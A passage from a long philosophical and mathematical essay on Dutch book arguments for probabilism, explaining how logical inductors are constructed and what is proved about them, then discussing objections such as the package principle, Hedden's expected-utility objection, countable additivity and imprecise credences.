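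The limit matters when the claims form an endless series. Suppose that on day n the traders can bet on whether digit number 10ⁿ is a 7. To profit reliably, a trader needs a polynomial-time way of predicting these digits, and it can't store a list of the answers because the list would be infinite. If the digits look random to every efficient trader, a price of 0.10 for each new claim is safe. The classical condition prohibited this price, even though it seemed reasonable at the start.

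Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion is in one respect stricter than the "no Dutch book" condition, although they describe it as a weakening of that condition. A price of 0 for rain can be classically coherent even when rain is possible. But suppose a reasoner sets a price of 0 every day for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A trader can collect a free share each day. It can't lose, and its possible gains have no limit, because there is always a plausible world in which all of its shares are worth 1. This counts as exploitation even though the trader may never be paid, since exploitation only requires gains that the proofs never exclude. It isn't a Dutch book, which has to make money in every state.

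### What the market is for

The criterion is hard to defend as advice on avoiding losses, because anyone who cared about money would want nearly the opposite. Garrabrant and colleagues ask us to imagine someone behind the market who has to trade at the listed prices, but they don't suggest that mathematicians are in this position. If someone were, a disastrous day 23 could bankrupt her without violating the criterion. A slow, unending loss would violate it, even though she might not lose a noticeable amount in her lifetime.

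Hájek's Czech book also has an exact counterpart here. If a trader exploits the prices, another trader can reverse all of its orders. Against this second trader, the reasoner's possible gains are unlimited and its possible losses are bounded. A reasoner who avoids exploitation also gives up these opportunities. If profit were the aim, we would have to know which kind of trader was more common.

So the argument needs something closer to the inconsistency reading, on which a bet only reveals a fault already in the credences. Garrabrant and colleagues use traders this way when they explain why the theory works. A trader is like an expert who knows one small thing, for example that a sentence and its double negation must agree, and who makes money only while the prices fail to reflect it, so the profit is a sign that the reasoner has missed a pattern.

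But the inconsistency reading doesn't cover everything the criterion rules out. It fits the double-negation trader, because there the reasoner has put two prices on what amounts to the same thing. Suppose instead that a program keeps printing theorems, each with a longer proof than the last, and the reasoner prices every new one at 0.50. It may never give two prices to anything it recognizes as the same. Its mistake is that it has seen many of these sentences turn out to be true and hasn't learned from them. This is a failure over time, whereas Ramsey and Armendt were concerned with conflicts between valuations that a person has at one time.

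Garrabrant and colleagues mostly defend the criterion by its consequences. They list seventeen features that writers have wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their theory to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and they prove that ten others follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, and compare it to how a single Dutch book condition yields all of probability theory. The argument is respectable, but it is only as strong as the case for the ten features, and a reasoner may acquire many of them only after an enormous time. They admit that people can disagree about how well the theory achieves these features.

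None of this is consequentialist in Demski's sense, since it doesn't start from the decisions that a reasoner faces. *Logical Induction* does express the hope that the theory will help researchers design AI systems that reason reliably about programs and about themselves. That is a reason to study logical inductors, but it doesn't show that a reasoner who violates the criterion will choose badly.

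It isn't obvious how to supply a consequentialist foundation. Demski started from the principle that nobody should choose a dominated option. Suppose someone can buy a ticket for 0.10 on the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, buying is better in every possible state, and if it is false, declining is. One of the two options is dominated, but the potential buyer can't tell which. A rule she could follow would have to balance the effort of working out the answer against its value. Leonard Savage asked for a theory of this kind in 1967, and Garrabrant and colleagues say theirs is not one, because logical induction includes no method for deciding which questions are worth thinking about.

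## How a logical inductor is built and what is proved about it

It isn't obvious that a computer program could produce prices that withstand every efficient trader, because there are infinitely many traders, each one responds to those same prices, and nobody can tell in advance which will do well. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem with three procedures. A market maker finds prices at which one given trader can gain almost nothing that day. A budget rule limits how much a trader can lose. A trading firm then combines all the efficient traders into one, so that the market maker only has to deal with a single trader.

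### A sentence about its own price

Even one trader is awkward, because its order depends on the prices and the prices must be set with its order taken into account. Logicians can write a sentence χ in arithmetic that is true if and only if its own price today is below 0.50, using the method by which Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence about its own unprovability.

Suppose a trader buys a share in χ when the price is below 0.50 and sells one otherwise. If the price is 0.49, χ is true, so the trader gains 0.51. If the price is 0.50, χ is false, so the trader gains 0.50 by selling a worthless share. The trader gains at least 0.50 at any price, so no market maker could set a price that avoids the loss.

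The trick requires a trader to switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 0.50. The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A permitted trader might buy one share at any price up to 0.49, sell one at any price from 0.51, and change its order steadily in between. It then orders nothing at 0.50, so the market maker can safely choose that price. In effect, a trader's orders can depend on prices only to a limited precision.

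Suppose each day n has its own sentence of this kind, $\chi_n$, which is true if and only if its price on day n is below a fixed number p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for $\chi_n$ on day n approaches p. If the price were well below p on infinitely many days, those days' sentences would all be true, and a trader could keep profiting by buying them. If it were well above p infinitely often, those sentences would be false, and a trader could keep profiting by selling them. The price therefore ends up so close to p that no efficient trader can tell which side of p it is on.

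### The market maker

When a trader deals in several sentences at once, finding suitable prices takes a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The trader's strategy for any one day mentions only finitely many sentences, so a list of prices for them is a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Let V be a list of trial prices, and let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares in φ that the trader would buy at those prices. The market maker adjusts each trial price as follows:

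$$V(\phi)\;\longmapsto\;\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi)+T(V)[\phi])\big).$$

The rule adds the number of shares the trader would buy to the price, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Since the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, this adjustment is a continuous map from the cube of possible prices to itself. Brouwer proved that every such map leaves at least one point unchanged.

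At that point, the trader buys φ only if its price is already 1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise it. A share that costs 1 can't yield a profit. Similarly, the trader sells φ only if its price is 0, and selling at that price can't yield a profit either. So the trader gains nothing that day in any world.

The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program can't write down exactly. The market maker therefore goes through the possible lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day n in every world. The search always ends, because any fractions close enough to the fixed point will do. The trader's total gain is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it doesn't exploit the prices.

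For example, if a trader buys 0.60 − p shares in φ at price p, it stops trading at 0.60, so the market maker sets that price. Prices set against a single trader therefore reflect only that trader's strategy. For prices to reflect more, the market maker needs an opponent that combines many strategies.

### The budget rule

If we simply added all the traders together, the losses of some might cancel the gains of others, and the total might fail to exploit prices that one of the traders does exploit. The budget rule prevents this by giving a trader a fixed sum b and checking before each day's trade how much it has left in every plausible world. If the day's order could cost more than that in any of these worlds, the rule shrinks the whole order until the trader can afford it in all of them.

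Suppose a trader has a budget of 5 and has lost 3 in one plausible world, leaving 2. If today's order would lose another 4 in that world, the trader may place only half the order, provided that half would not exceed its remaining budget in any other plausible world. If the trader's original strategy has already lost the full 5 in some plausible world on an earlier day, the trader must stop trading.

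A trader that exploits the prices can lose at most some fixed amount, so with a large enough budget, the rule never changes its orders.

### The trading firm

To list all the efficient traders, the firm pairs every computer program with every polynomial. On day n, it runs a trader's program for at most the number of steps that the trader's polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, the trader places no order. Trader number k joins the firm on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.

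The firm doesn't know which budget suits which trader, so it gives each trader every whole-number budget. If $B_n^{k,b}$ is the order of trader k under budget b on day n, the firm's order is

$$F_n=\sum_k\sum_b 2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{k,b}.$$

The firm can calculate the infinite sum over budgets because a budget larger than anything the trader could have lost so far has no effect on the trader's orders.

The shrinking weights limit the firm's losses. A trader with budget b never loses more than b in a plausible world, so the firm never loses more than the sum of $b\,2^{-k-b}$ over all k and b, which is 2.

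Each day, the firm states how it would respond to any prices, and the market maker then chooses prices at which the response gains at most $2^{-n}$. The firm's disadvantage is that it has to commit itself first. These prices form a logical inductor, and the proof is now short. Suppose that trader k exploits them. With some budget b, its gain G can grow without limit. The firm's gain is at least

$$2^{-k-b}\,G-2,$$

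so that would grow without limit too. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below 1, so no efficient trader exploits the prices. Missing the first k − 1 days makes no difference, since trader k's gains and losses on those days are finite.

The same inequality bounds what each trader can win. Since the firm's gain is below 1, G is always less than $3\times 2^{k+b}$. For trader number 100 with a budget of 1, the bound is about 7.6 × 10³⁰. This is finite, which is all the criterion requires, but a useful insight that comes hundredth on the list may have very little influence on the prices for a very long time.

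The algorithm receives no explanation of what its sentences mean. When it is connected to a theorem prover for arithmetic, its only input is reports such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true". Everything it learns about numbers comes from traders that profit from patterns in these reports and in one another's effects on the prices.

### A Dutch book spread over time

The theorems about logical inductors apply to any prices that meet the criterion, however a program produces them. According to the first, the price of every sentence settles down in the end:

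$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)\quad\text{exists.}$$

If a price kept swinging from below 0.40 to above 0.50 and back, a trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 0.10 a round. The full proof makes the orders continuous and limits the trader to holding one share at a time. Without that limit, the trader might buy 10 shares in one round, 100 in the next and 1,000 after that, and its possible losses would be unbounded.

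The second theorem is that the limiting prices are coherent. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that it is enough to check three conditions:

- If the theory proves φ, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)=1$.
- If the theory refutes φ, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)=0$.
- If the theory refutes "φ and ψ", then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi\text{ or }\psi)=\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)+\mathbb{P}_\infty(\psi)$.

To see why the third holds, suppose that φ and ψ are provably incompatible but that their prices settle at those from the weather example, 0.40 for φ, 0.30 for ψ and 0.80 for "φ or ψ". In the limit, "φ or ψ" costs 0.10 more than φ and ψ together. So from some day on, their incompatibility has been proved and the difference is always at least 0.05. Consider a trader that waits until that day and then, every day, sells one share in "φ or ψ" and buys one share in φ and one in ψ. The shares cancel out in every plausible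 world, so the trader gains at least 0.05 a day without risk, and its total profit grows without limit.

This is the bookmaker's original set of bets, repeated every day. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) also describe the proof as a standard Dutch book argument translated into the language of traders. The bets must be repeated because the definition of a logical inductor allows any single guaranteed loss. The trader has to wait until the prices settle, because before then the gap might close or change direction. Nobody needs to know which day the trader should start, because the efficient traders include one for every possible starting day, and a logical inductor can't be exploited by any of them.

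The limiting price of a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 1/2, another for at most 1/4, another for at most 1/8, and so on. It would never spend more than 1 in total, but it would own more and more shares, and there would always be a plausible world in which each share was worth 1.

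One such sentence is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", if it is consistent. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of this sentence, but it does become nearly certain of each finite version, such as "no proof of fewer than a million symbols leads to a contradiction". This holds even if the number of symbols increases from day to day as fast as any computable function.

### Beliefs that arrive before the proofs

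Garrabrant and colleagues think the main attraction of logical inductors is that their beliefs become reasonable before proofs are found. Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement by itself. A reasoner could assign credence 0 to every sentence until its proof appeared and 1 from then on, and it would eventually be right about every theorem. Abram Demski had also published a computable method in 2012 whose credences become coherent in the limit.

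Suppose a program runs for a very long time on each input n, always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and nobody can prove in general that it does. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each $\phi_n$ is a theorem, because running the program on n proves it, but on later inputs this takes longer and longer. Writing down the sentences takes hardly any time. For any such sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently,

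$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)=1.$$

So the inductor comes to expect each new theorem by the day it comes up, even if the proof is a million days away.

A trader could exploit prices that broke this rule by buying a share in $\phi_n$ on a day when it cost less than 0.90, waiting for the proof, and only then buying again. It would never have more than 0.90 at risk, and each completed purchase would earn at least 0.10. If the price kept falling below 0.90, the trader's gains would grow without limit, although it might wait a very long time between purchases. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

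Inductors also learn how sentences constrain one another. On day n, the prices of "the output on n is 0", "the output on n is 1" and "the output on n is 2" come to add up to nearly 1, although the inductor may be unable to predict which is true. This is a kind of approximate coherence before the limit, but only for relationships that a program can list efficiently.

### Hard digits and calibrated prices

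When no efficient method predicts whether the sentences in a sequence are true, the inductor falls back on how often they are true. To state this exactly, we need a definition of "unpredictable". Consider every way of picking out an infinite series of sentences from the sequence by an efficient calculation that may use the market's prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences approaches p on every such selection. In that case

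$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)=p.$$

If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they appear to be, the inductor's price for "the digit is a 7" approaches 0.10 along a sequence of digits that are far enough out. The inductor itself must also be unable to compute these digits by the time it prices them, because the selections may use its prices, which would reveal anything it had computed. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. Each price still goes to 0 or 1 eventually, once a proof settles whether the digit is a 7.

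Suppose the inductor instead kept pricing these claims at 0.08. A trader could buy a share each time it did, as long as the trader never held too many unsettled shares at once. The trader's purchases are one of the selections in the definition, so about a tenth of its shares would pay 1, and it would gain 0.02 a share on average. The proof turns any bias in the prices into a trading strategy.

A related theorem about calibration applies to sequences of sentences that the theory eventually settles. If infinitely many sentences in such a sequence have a price close to 0.80 on the day they come up, and the share of these that are true approaches a limit, that limit is close to 0.80.

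The condition about the limit is necessary. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if some remote digit of π is even and all false if it is odd, so a price of 0.50 for each is sensible. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true, and if the next cluster, of 10,000, is false, at least 90 per cent are then false. The prices look badly calibrated most of the time, although nobody could have done better. The inductor's average error is guaranteed to shrink to zero only on selections where an efficient calculation can determine whether the earlier sentences were true before the next one arrives.

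### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor can also have credences about its own future credences, since a program computes them and the language of arithmetic can describe programs. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the price that φ will have next year. The inductor's estimate of X on day n is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X)=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{P}_n\!\left(X>\tfrac{i}{n}\right),$$

which is the price of a bundle of shares that pays approximately X. Let f(n) be some later day. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

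$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Big(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)-\mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big)\Big)=0.$$

The inductor thus learns not to expect its price for a sentence to rise or fall on average. Conditionalization has a similar property, but the inductor's prices change with further computation and new proofs as well as with new empirical facts.

Suppose that φ costs 0.40 today but the inductor estimates that its price next year will be 0.60. A trader can buy a share in φ for 0.40 and sell, for 0.60, a bundle that pays next year's price. Next year, the trader sells its share, and the proceeds cover what it owes on the bundle. It keeps about 0.20 whatever the price is then, and if there were infinitely many opportunities like this, it could exploit the prices.

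Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on its later price for φ being above 0.95, the inductor's current price for φ is at least about 0.95. Unlimited trust would be a mistake. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price next year is below 0.50. Conditional on that price being 0.50 or more, the inductor should be certain that the sentence is false, however high the later price is. The theorem avoids this case by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one.

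### How long is the long run?

The algorithm's prices converge to probabilities, even though the probability axioms aren't built into it, because any other limit would let some trader profit forever. The result still relies on the assumptions that plausible worlds respect "and", "or" and "not" and that a trader's gains on different shares add up. The classical Dutch book theorem relies on the same assumptions. Logical induction adds a reasoner that can reach coherent credences without knowing all the logical facts at the start.

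But coherence in the limit doesn't set a date by which a person whose credences match the weather prices should change them. The theorems about timely learning have a similar weakness. They guarantee that the price of $\phi_n$ will be within 0.01 of the right value from some day onwards, but they don't limit how late that day can be.

No better algorithm could remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1. We could then test whether any sentence was provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day, later than the calculated one, on which the price was outside that margin. The first search succeeds if the sentence is provable, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because its limiting price is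 then below 1. But logicians have proved that no program can decide which sentences are provable in a theory as strong as arithmetic, so no program can calculate those days.

The particular algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, since the market maker finds its prices by trying one list of fractions after another. Garrabrant and colleagues say they never intended it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis about a series of observations. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors share its basic idea. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will lead to practical methods too, perhaps using a small set of very fast traders and approximate prices. They leave open the empirical question of whether these would work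 well.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that a more useful theory than logical induction would have to set upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve and give effective estimates of how much computation a task will take. Logical induction does neither, and without such estimates we can't use it to predict how well an actual reasoner will do.

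### From prices to choices

A logical inductor also makes no decisions, even about which questions to work on. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a theory of rational choice that, like logical induction, does not assume logical omniscience.

Their agent considers hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommendation with a promised reward. For instance, the recommendation might be to buy a ticket on each new digit of π, and the promised reward a certain profit. Roughly, the theory requires the agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those that reliably yield the high rewards promised. The agent can therefore learn from experience which hypotheses are reliable, without having to know all the consequences of its options before it chooses.

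Oesterheld and colleagues give up logical omniscience for a further reason. They argue that it leads to contradictions when an agent's environment can contain a description of the agent itself, as happens in games, where the other players try to predict what the agent will do. The sentence χ raises a similar difficulty, because its truth depends on the price the market gives it. They also prove a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result about which outcomes players can sustain. Their theorem concerns the strategies that the agents they study can settle on when they play against one another.

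This standard comes closer than logical induction to the consequentialist foundation that Demski wanted, because it judges the agent by the rewards from its own decisions rather than by the profits of imaginary traders. But it constrains the agent only in the long run. No finite series of bad choices can violate a requirement to test something infinitely often, so an agent could meet that requirement and still choose badly for any finite length of time.

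## Does a degree of belief commit anyone to bets at its price?

A logical inductor's credences are its prices by definition, but the claim that a person's credences match her prices requires an argument. Both readings of the Dutch book depend on this claim, since both assume that a person with a credence of 0.80 in "rain or snow" regards 0.80 as the right price for the ticket. They also assume that she values several tickets together at the sum of their separate prices.

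### Good bets that make a bad pair

The assumption that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth separately is called the package principle. Frederic Schick criticized it in 1986, and Patrick Maher later did too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has 4 dollars and needs 2 of them for the bus. He might take either of two 2-dollar wagers alone for a chance to afford a newspaper as well, but refuse to take both together because he could lose his bus fare and have to walk.

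Suppose the ride has a utility of 10 for him, and a newspaper costs 3 dollars and has a utility of 1. The two wagers are independent, and each has an even chance of paying 5 dollars. If he declines both, he rides without a newspaper, for a utility of 10. If he takes one, he is sure of the ride and has an even chance of the newspaper, for an expected utility of 10.5. If he takes both, he walks home with probability 1/4 and otherwise rides with a newspaper, for an expected utility of only 8.25. His credences are coherent and he maximizes expected utility, yet he would accept either wager alone and refuse the pair.

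A package can also be worth more than the sum of its parts, as when two prizes are each too small to buy a bus ticket but together are enough. Hájek points out that if credences simply are betting prices, and sensible prices don't always add up, then sensible credences don't always have to add up either. If credences are something else, he notes, a theorem about prices doesn't yet establish anything about them.

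One answer is to keep the stakes small, as de Finetti did. If the wagers cost two cents instead of two dollars, the man can lose both and still catch the bus. But Ramsey noticed that people are reluctant to bother with trifles, so the bother of a very small bet may also count against taking it. Some stakes may be neither too large nor too small, but an argument limited to them covers fewer situations.

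The other standard answer is to make the prizes amounts of utility, so that each prize adds a fixed amount to the person's utility whatever else she wins. The package principle then raises no problem about prizes, but we need a way to measure utility. As Hájek notes, the usual way is a representation theorem like Ramsey's, which derives both utilities and probabilities from a person's preferences. Such a theorem is already an argument for probabilism, so it makes the Dutch book argument redundant. Anyone who still wants to rely on the Dutch book argument needs an account of utility that doesn't rely on probabilities.

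Neither answer helps when placing one bet affects the chances of winning another. In Hájek's example, he is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. He would happily bet on either claim alone, but a bet on Labour makes him less confident about her mood, even if the stake is tiny. We can't set such cases aside, because a person's only incoherent credences might concern claims like these, and the argument is supposed to count against every violation of the axioms.

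A person's degree of belief can be the wrong price even for a single bet. Hájek adapts an example from Colin Howson about a person who thinks it unlikely that she would ever know the CIA was spying on her if it were. A bet that she will know, called off if the CIA is not spying on her, is still a good buy. The bet counts only if somebody establishes that the CIA is spying on her, and by then she will know.

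These cases refute the package principle as a general law, but they do little to defend the person with the weather prices. Her three tickets cost less than a pound each, and buying one doesn't change the weather or the value of the others, so if she finds each trade fair but the package unfair, she can't explain the difference by something like a missed bus or an angry spouse.

### Hedden's objection

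In 2013, Brian Hedden raised a problem that arises even for one small bet with no side effects. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, illustrates it with Cináed, who has a credence of 0.60 that it will rain and 0.20 that it won't. If Cináed's price for a ticket matches his credence, he should be glad to sell for £65 a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. Hedden thinks he should instead weigh each result by his credence in it. Cináed would lose £35 if it rained and gain £65 if it didn't, so the total is

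$$0.60\times(-35)+0.20\times 65=-8,$$

and he should refuse.

The two rules are sure to agree only if his credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, a condition Hedden calls Negation Coherence. This condition follows from the normalization and additivity axioms, so the premise that links credences to prices already contains part of the conclusion.

Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, work out what a person's prices should be without this condition. If c(A) is her credence in A, the price at which she expects to gain nothing from buying or selling is

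$$q(A)=\frac{c(A)}{c(A)+c(\text{not }A)} .$$

Cináed's prices are therefore 0.75 for rain and 0.25 for no rain. These add up to 1, so a bookmaker can't combine bets at those prices to guarantee Cináed a loss.

The person with the weather credences may also avoid the Dutch book. Calculating a fair price of 0.80 for her rain-or-snow ticket gives losing a weight of 0.20, but none of her three credences is for "neither". If that credence is 12/35, or about 0.343, her price for "rain or snow" is 0.80/(0.80 + 12/35) = 0.70. If her credences in "not rain" and "not snow" are 0.60 and 0.70, her prices for rain and snow stay at 0.40 and 0.30. All her prices are then coherent although her credences are not, and the original book fails.

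The formula's prices are not always coherent. In one of Wroński and Godziszewski's examples, a person has a credence of 1/3 in each of three states and 1/2 in each pair of states. The formula gives prices of 2/5 and 3/5, which still aren't additive, so a bookmaker can exploit this person. In another example, the person has credences of −1/3, 2/3 and −1 in the three states and −3 in a tautology, yet the prices of the states are a coherent 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Immunity to Dutch books is therefore not enough to make credences reasonable.

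### Two replies from Pettigrew

Pettigrew's first reply is that Cináed may use either rule, pricing a ticket at his credence or by expected utility. On this view, his credences are irrational if they permit a set of trades that is sure to lose money. This saves the Dutch book argument, but only if someone with incoherent credences is permitted to set prices equal to them.

Intuition is divided on whether a degree of belief commits anyone to bets at its price. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.99 in a claim and 0.99 in its negation. If her price matches her credence, she may pay £98 for a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true, although she is equally confident that she will lose. Expected utility sensibly limits her to £50. But suppose that Dima and Esther both have a credence of 0 in no rain, while Dima's credence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. Expected utility tells both of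 them to pay anything up to £100 for a £100 ticket on rain, because neither gives any weight to losing. Yet surely Dima may refuse to pay £99, given a credence of only 0.01 in rain.

Expected utility also gives conflicting advice to incoherent people. Suppose Cináed now has a credence of 0.60 in rain and 0.40 in no rain, but 0.20 in each of "rain with wind" and "rain without wind", and 0.30 in each of "no rain with wind" and "no rain without wind". He must buy one of two £4 tickets. The first pays £10 if it rains, and the second pays £10 if it doesn't. If he considers only rain and no rain, the first ticket has an expected gain of £2 and the second of zero. If he considers the wind too, the figures are reversed. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to treat expected utility as one permissible guide among others. Hedden instead attributes the conflict to the credences.

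The second reply drops the bets and keeps Hedden's rule. Take the person who has just escaped the weather book, with credences of 0.40 in rain, 0.60 in no rain, 0.80 in "rain or snow" and 12/35 in neither. Offer her a choice between two options:

| Option | Rain | Snow | Neither | How she evaluates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 101 | 101 | 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 101 = 100.6 |
| Second | 98 | 98 | 99 | 0.80 × 98 + 12/35 × 99 ≈ 112.3 |

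She chooses the second, which is worse in every state. Her credences in rain and no rain add up to 1, but her credences in "rain or snow" and "neither" add up to about 1.14, which inflates the second total.

Pettigrew proves that someone who maximizes expected utility avoids all such mistakes if and only if her credences are a probability function multiplied by a constant M, which is above 0 and at most 1. For her credences to be a probability function themselves, M must be exactly 1, but M doesn't affect her choices, since it multiplies every expected utility equally. To establish that M must be 1, Pettigrew returns to the original pricing rule for one special case. Because of Dima's case, he thinks even Hedden should agree that someone with a credence of 0 in contradictions but less than 1 in a tautology will sell the ticket on the tautology for less than it is certain to pay.

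She could protect herself by always calculating with rain, snow and neither as separate states. Wroński and Godziszewski consider this method, which always gives additive prices if her credences in the states are positive. But her credence of 0.80 in "rain or snow" would then not affect anything she did. Hedden's objection is therefore a serious problem for the Dutch book but a much smaller one for probabilism. If all of a person's credences guide her choices by expected utility, nearly all the axioms follow from the principle that she shouldn't prefer an option that is certain to be worse.

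### Infinitely many tickets

The package principle is hardest to defend in the argument for countable additivity, the additivity axiom for infinite lists of claims. Suppose someone will draw a positive whole number, and a person treats all the numbers alike, as de Finetti wanted to allow, with a credence of 0 in each. Her price for a ticket on any number is then 0, so when the bookmaker asks for a ticket on every number, she gives them all away. Exactly one ticket pays, and she loses 1.

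The same method works against any violation in this direction. If a claim can come true in infinitely many separate ways, her price for a ticket on the claim may exceed the sum of her prices for tickets on each of those ways. The bookmaker then sells her the ticket on the claim and buys from her a ticket on each way, and she loses the difference.

However, no finite part of this transaction is a Dutch book. If she has given away tickets on the first million numbers, she loses only if one of them comes up, and her credence in that is 0. Savage agreed with de Finetti that rationality doesn't require countable additivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that treating all the numbers alike seems consistent when there is no reason to favour any. Since nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets, only the inconsistency reading could support countable additivity.

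There is another reason to distrust infinite packages, which is that they can also ruin people who obey countable additivity. Suppose the probability of drawing 1 is 1/2, of drawing 2 is 1/4, of drawing 3 is 1/8, and so on. A person may take any of these bets:

- Lose 1 if the number is 1, and gain 3 if it is 2.
- Lose 4 if it is 2, and gain 9 if it is 3.
- Lose 10 if it is 3, and gain 21 if it is 4.

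The list continues forever. Each loss is one more than the previous gain, and each gain is one more than twice the loss in the same bet. Every bet is favourable. The first has expected value −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4, and the second has −1 + 9/8 = 1/8. But if she takes them all, she loses 1 whatever the number is, because 3 − 4, 9 − 10 and every later pair come to −1.

In 1999, Vann McGee proved a general result of this sort for anyone whose credences aren't confined to finitely many possibilities and who sets no limit on how valuable a prize can be. He concluded that such a person has no rational plan when there are infinitely many bets. Hájek suggests instead that being vulnerable to an infinite book is not always a sign of irrationality.

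A defender of countable additivity can point out that the tickets on the whole numbers all have a stake of 1, while the stakes in the list above grow without limit. We might trust infinite packages when their stakes are bounded, but the finite Dutch book argument doesn't support this further principle. De Finetti could consistently accept every finite book and reject the extension to infinite packages.

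### A price to buy and a price to sell

Many people can't name one price at which they would both buy and sell a ticket. Some of the reasons have little to do with belief. Darrell Rowbottom noted in 2007 that a seller receives money now and may have to pay later, whereas a buyer pays now and has to wait for any payout. But the gap between someone's buying and selling prices can also reflect limited evidence. Someone who knows almost nothing about tomorrow's weather might buy a rain ticket at up to 0.30, sell one at 0.50 or more, and decline to trade in between.

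Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed theories for such people. Theorists represent these people's imprecise credence by a set of probability distributions or by a lower and an upper number. The lower number is the highest price at which the person would buy the bet, and the upper number is the lowest price at which they would sell it.

If a person buys rain tickets at 0.30 and sells them at 0.50, a bookmaker who sells her one and buys it back pays her 0.20. Trades at these prices cannot guarantee her a loss. The same is true for anyone if some probability distribution puts each ticket's expected value between their buying and selling prices, because every trade they accept is then fair or favourable under that distribution, and such trades never add up to a sure loss.

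Her buying prices do break the probability axioms. Selling a rain ticket for 0.50 is equivalent to buying a ticket on "not rain" for 0.50, so her buying prices for "rain" and "not rain" are 0.30 and 0.50, which add up to 0.80 instead of 1. Coherence is still enough to avoid a Dutch book, but C. A. B. Smith showed in 1961 that people whose buying and selling prices differ can avoid one without having probabilities.

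Imprecise prices are still constrained. If she buys "rain or snow" at 0.80 and sells rain at 0.40 and snow at 0.30, the original book still works. But she could avoid every book by never paying more than 0 for a ticket or selling one for less than 1. She would then be safe but have no useful opinions, so immunity can't be the only aim.

Some statisticians have a different reason to do without single probabilities. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, considers a researcher who knows nothing about a quantity before seeing the data, and who would say only that the prior probability of a hypothesis about it is "between 0 and 1". Martin relies on the false confidence theorem of Balch and colleagues (2019), which states that for any method of turning the data into a probability distribution over the quantity, there are false hypotheses that will receive a high probability as often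 as we like.

For example, suppose a researcher measures a length once, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 mm, and treats all lengths as equally likely beforehand. After any reading, she will be over 99 per cent sure that the true length isn't within 0.01 mm of 30 mm, even if the true length is exactly 30 mm. A Bayesian can reply that this confidence is reasonable, because such a narrow range is very unlikely to contain the truth. Martin answers that narrow hypotheses can be true and that the problem also affects hypotheses that look ordinary. He judges a method by how often it misleads people in repeated use, so his case for imprecision doesn't depend on anyone's betting behaviour.

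### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. His argument concerns a certain gain that they may pass up. A person learns that she will get two offers, one after the other, about some claim H:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

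If her credence in H is a single number p, the expected value of A is 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. The expected value of B is 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every number is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so she will want at least one of the bets.

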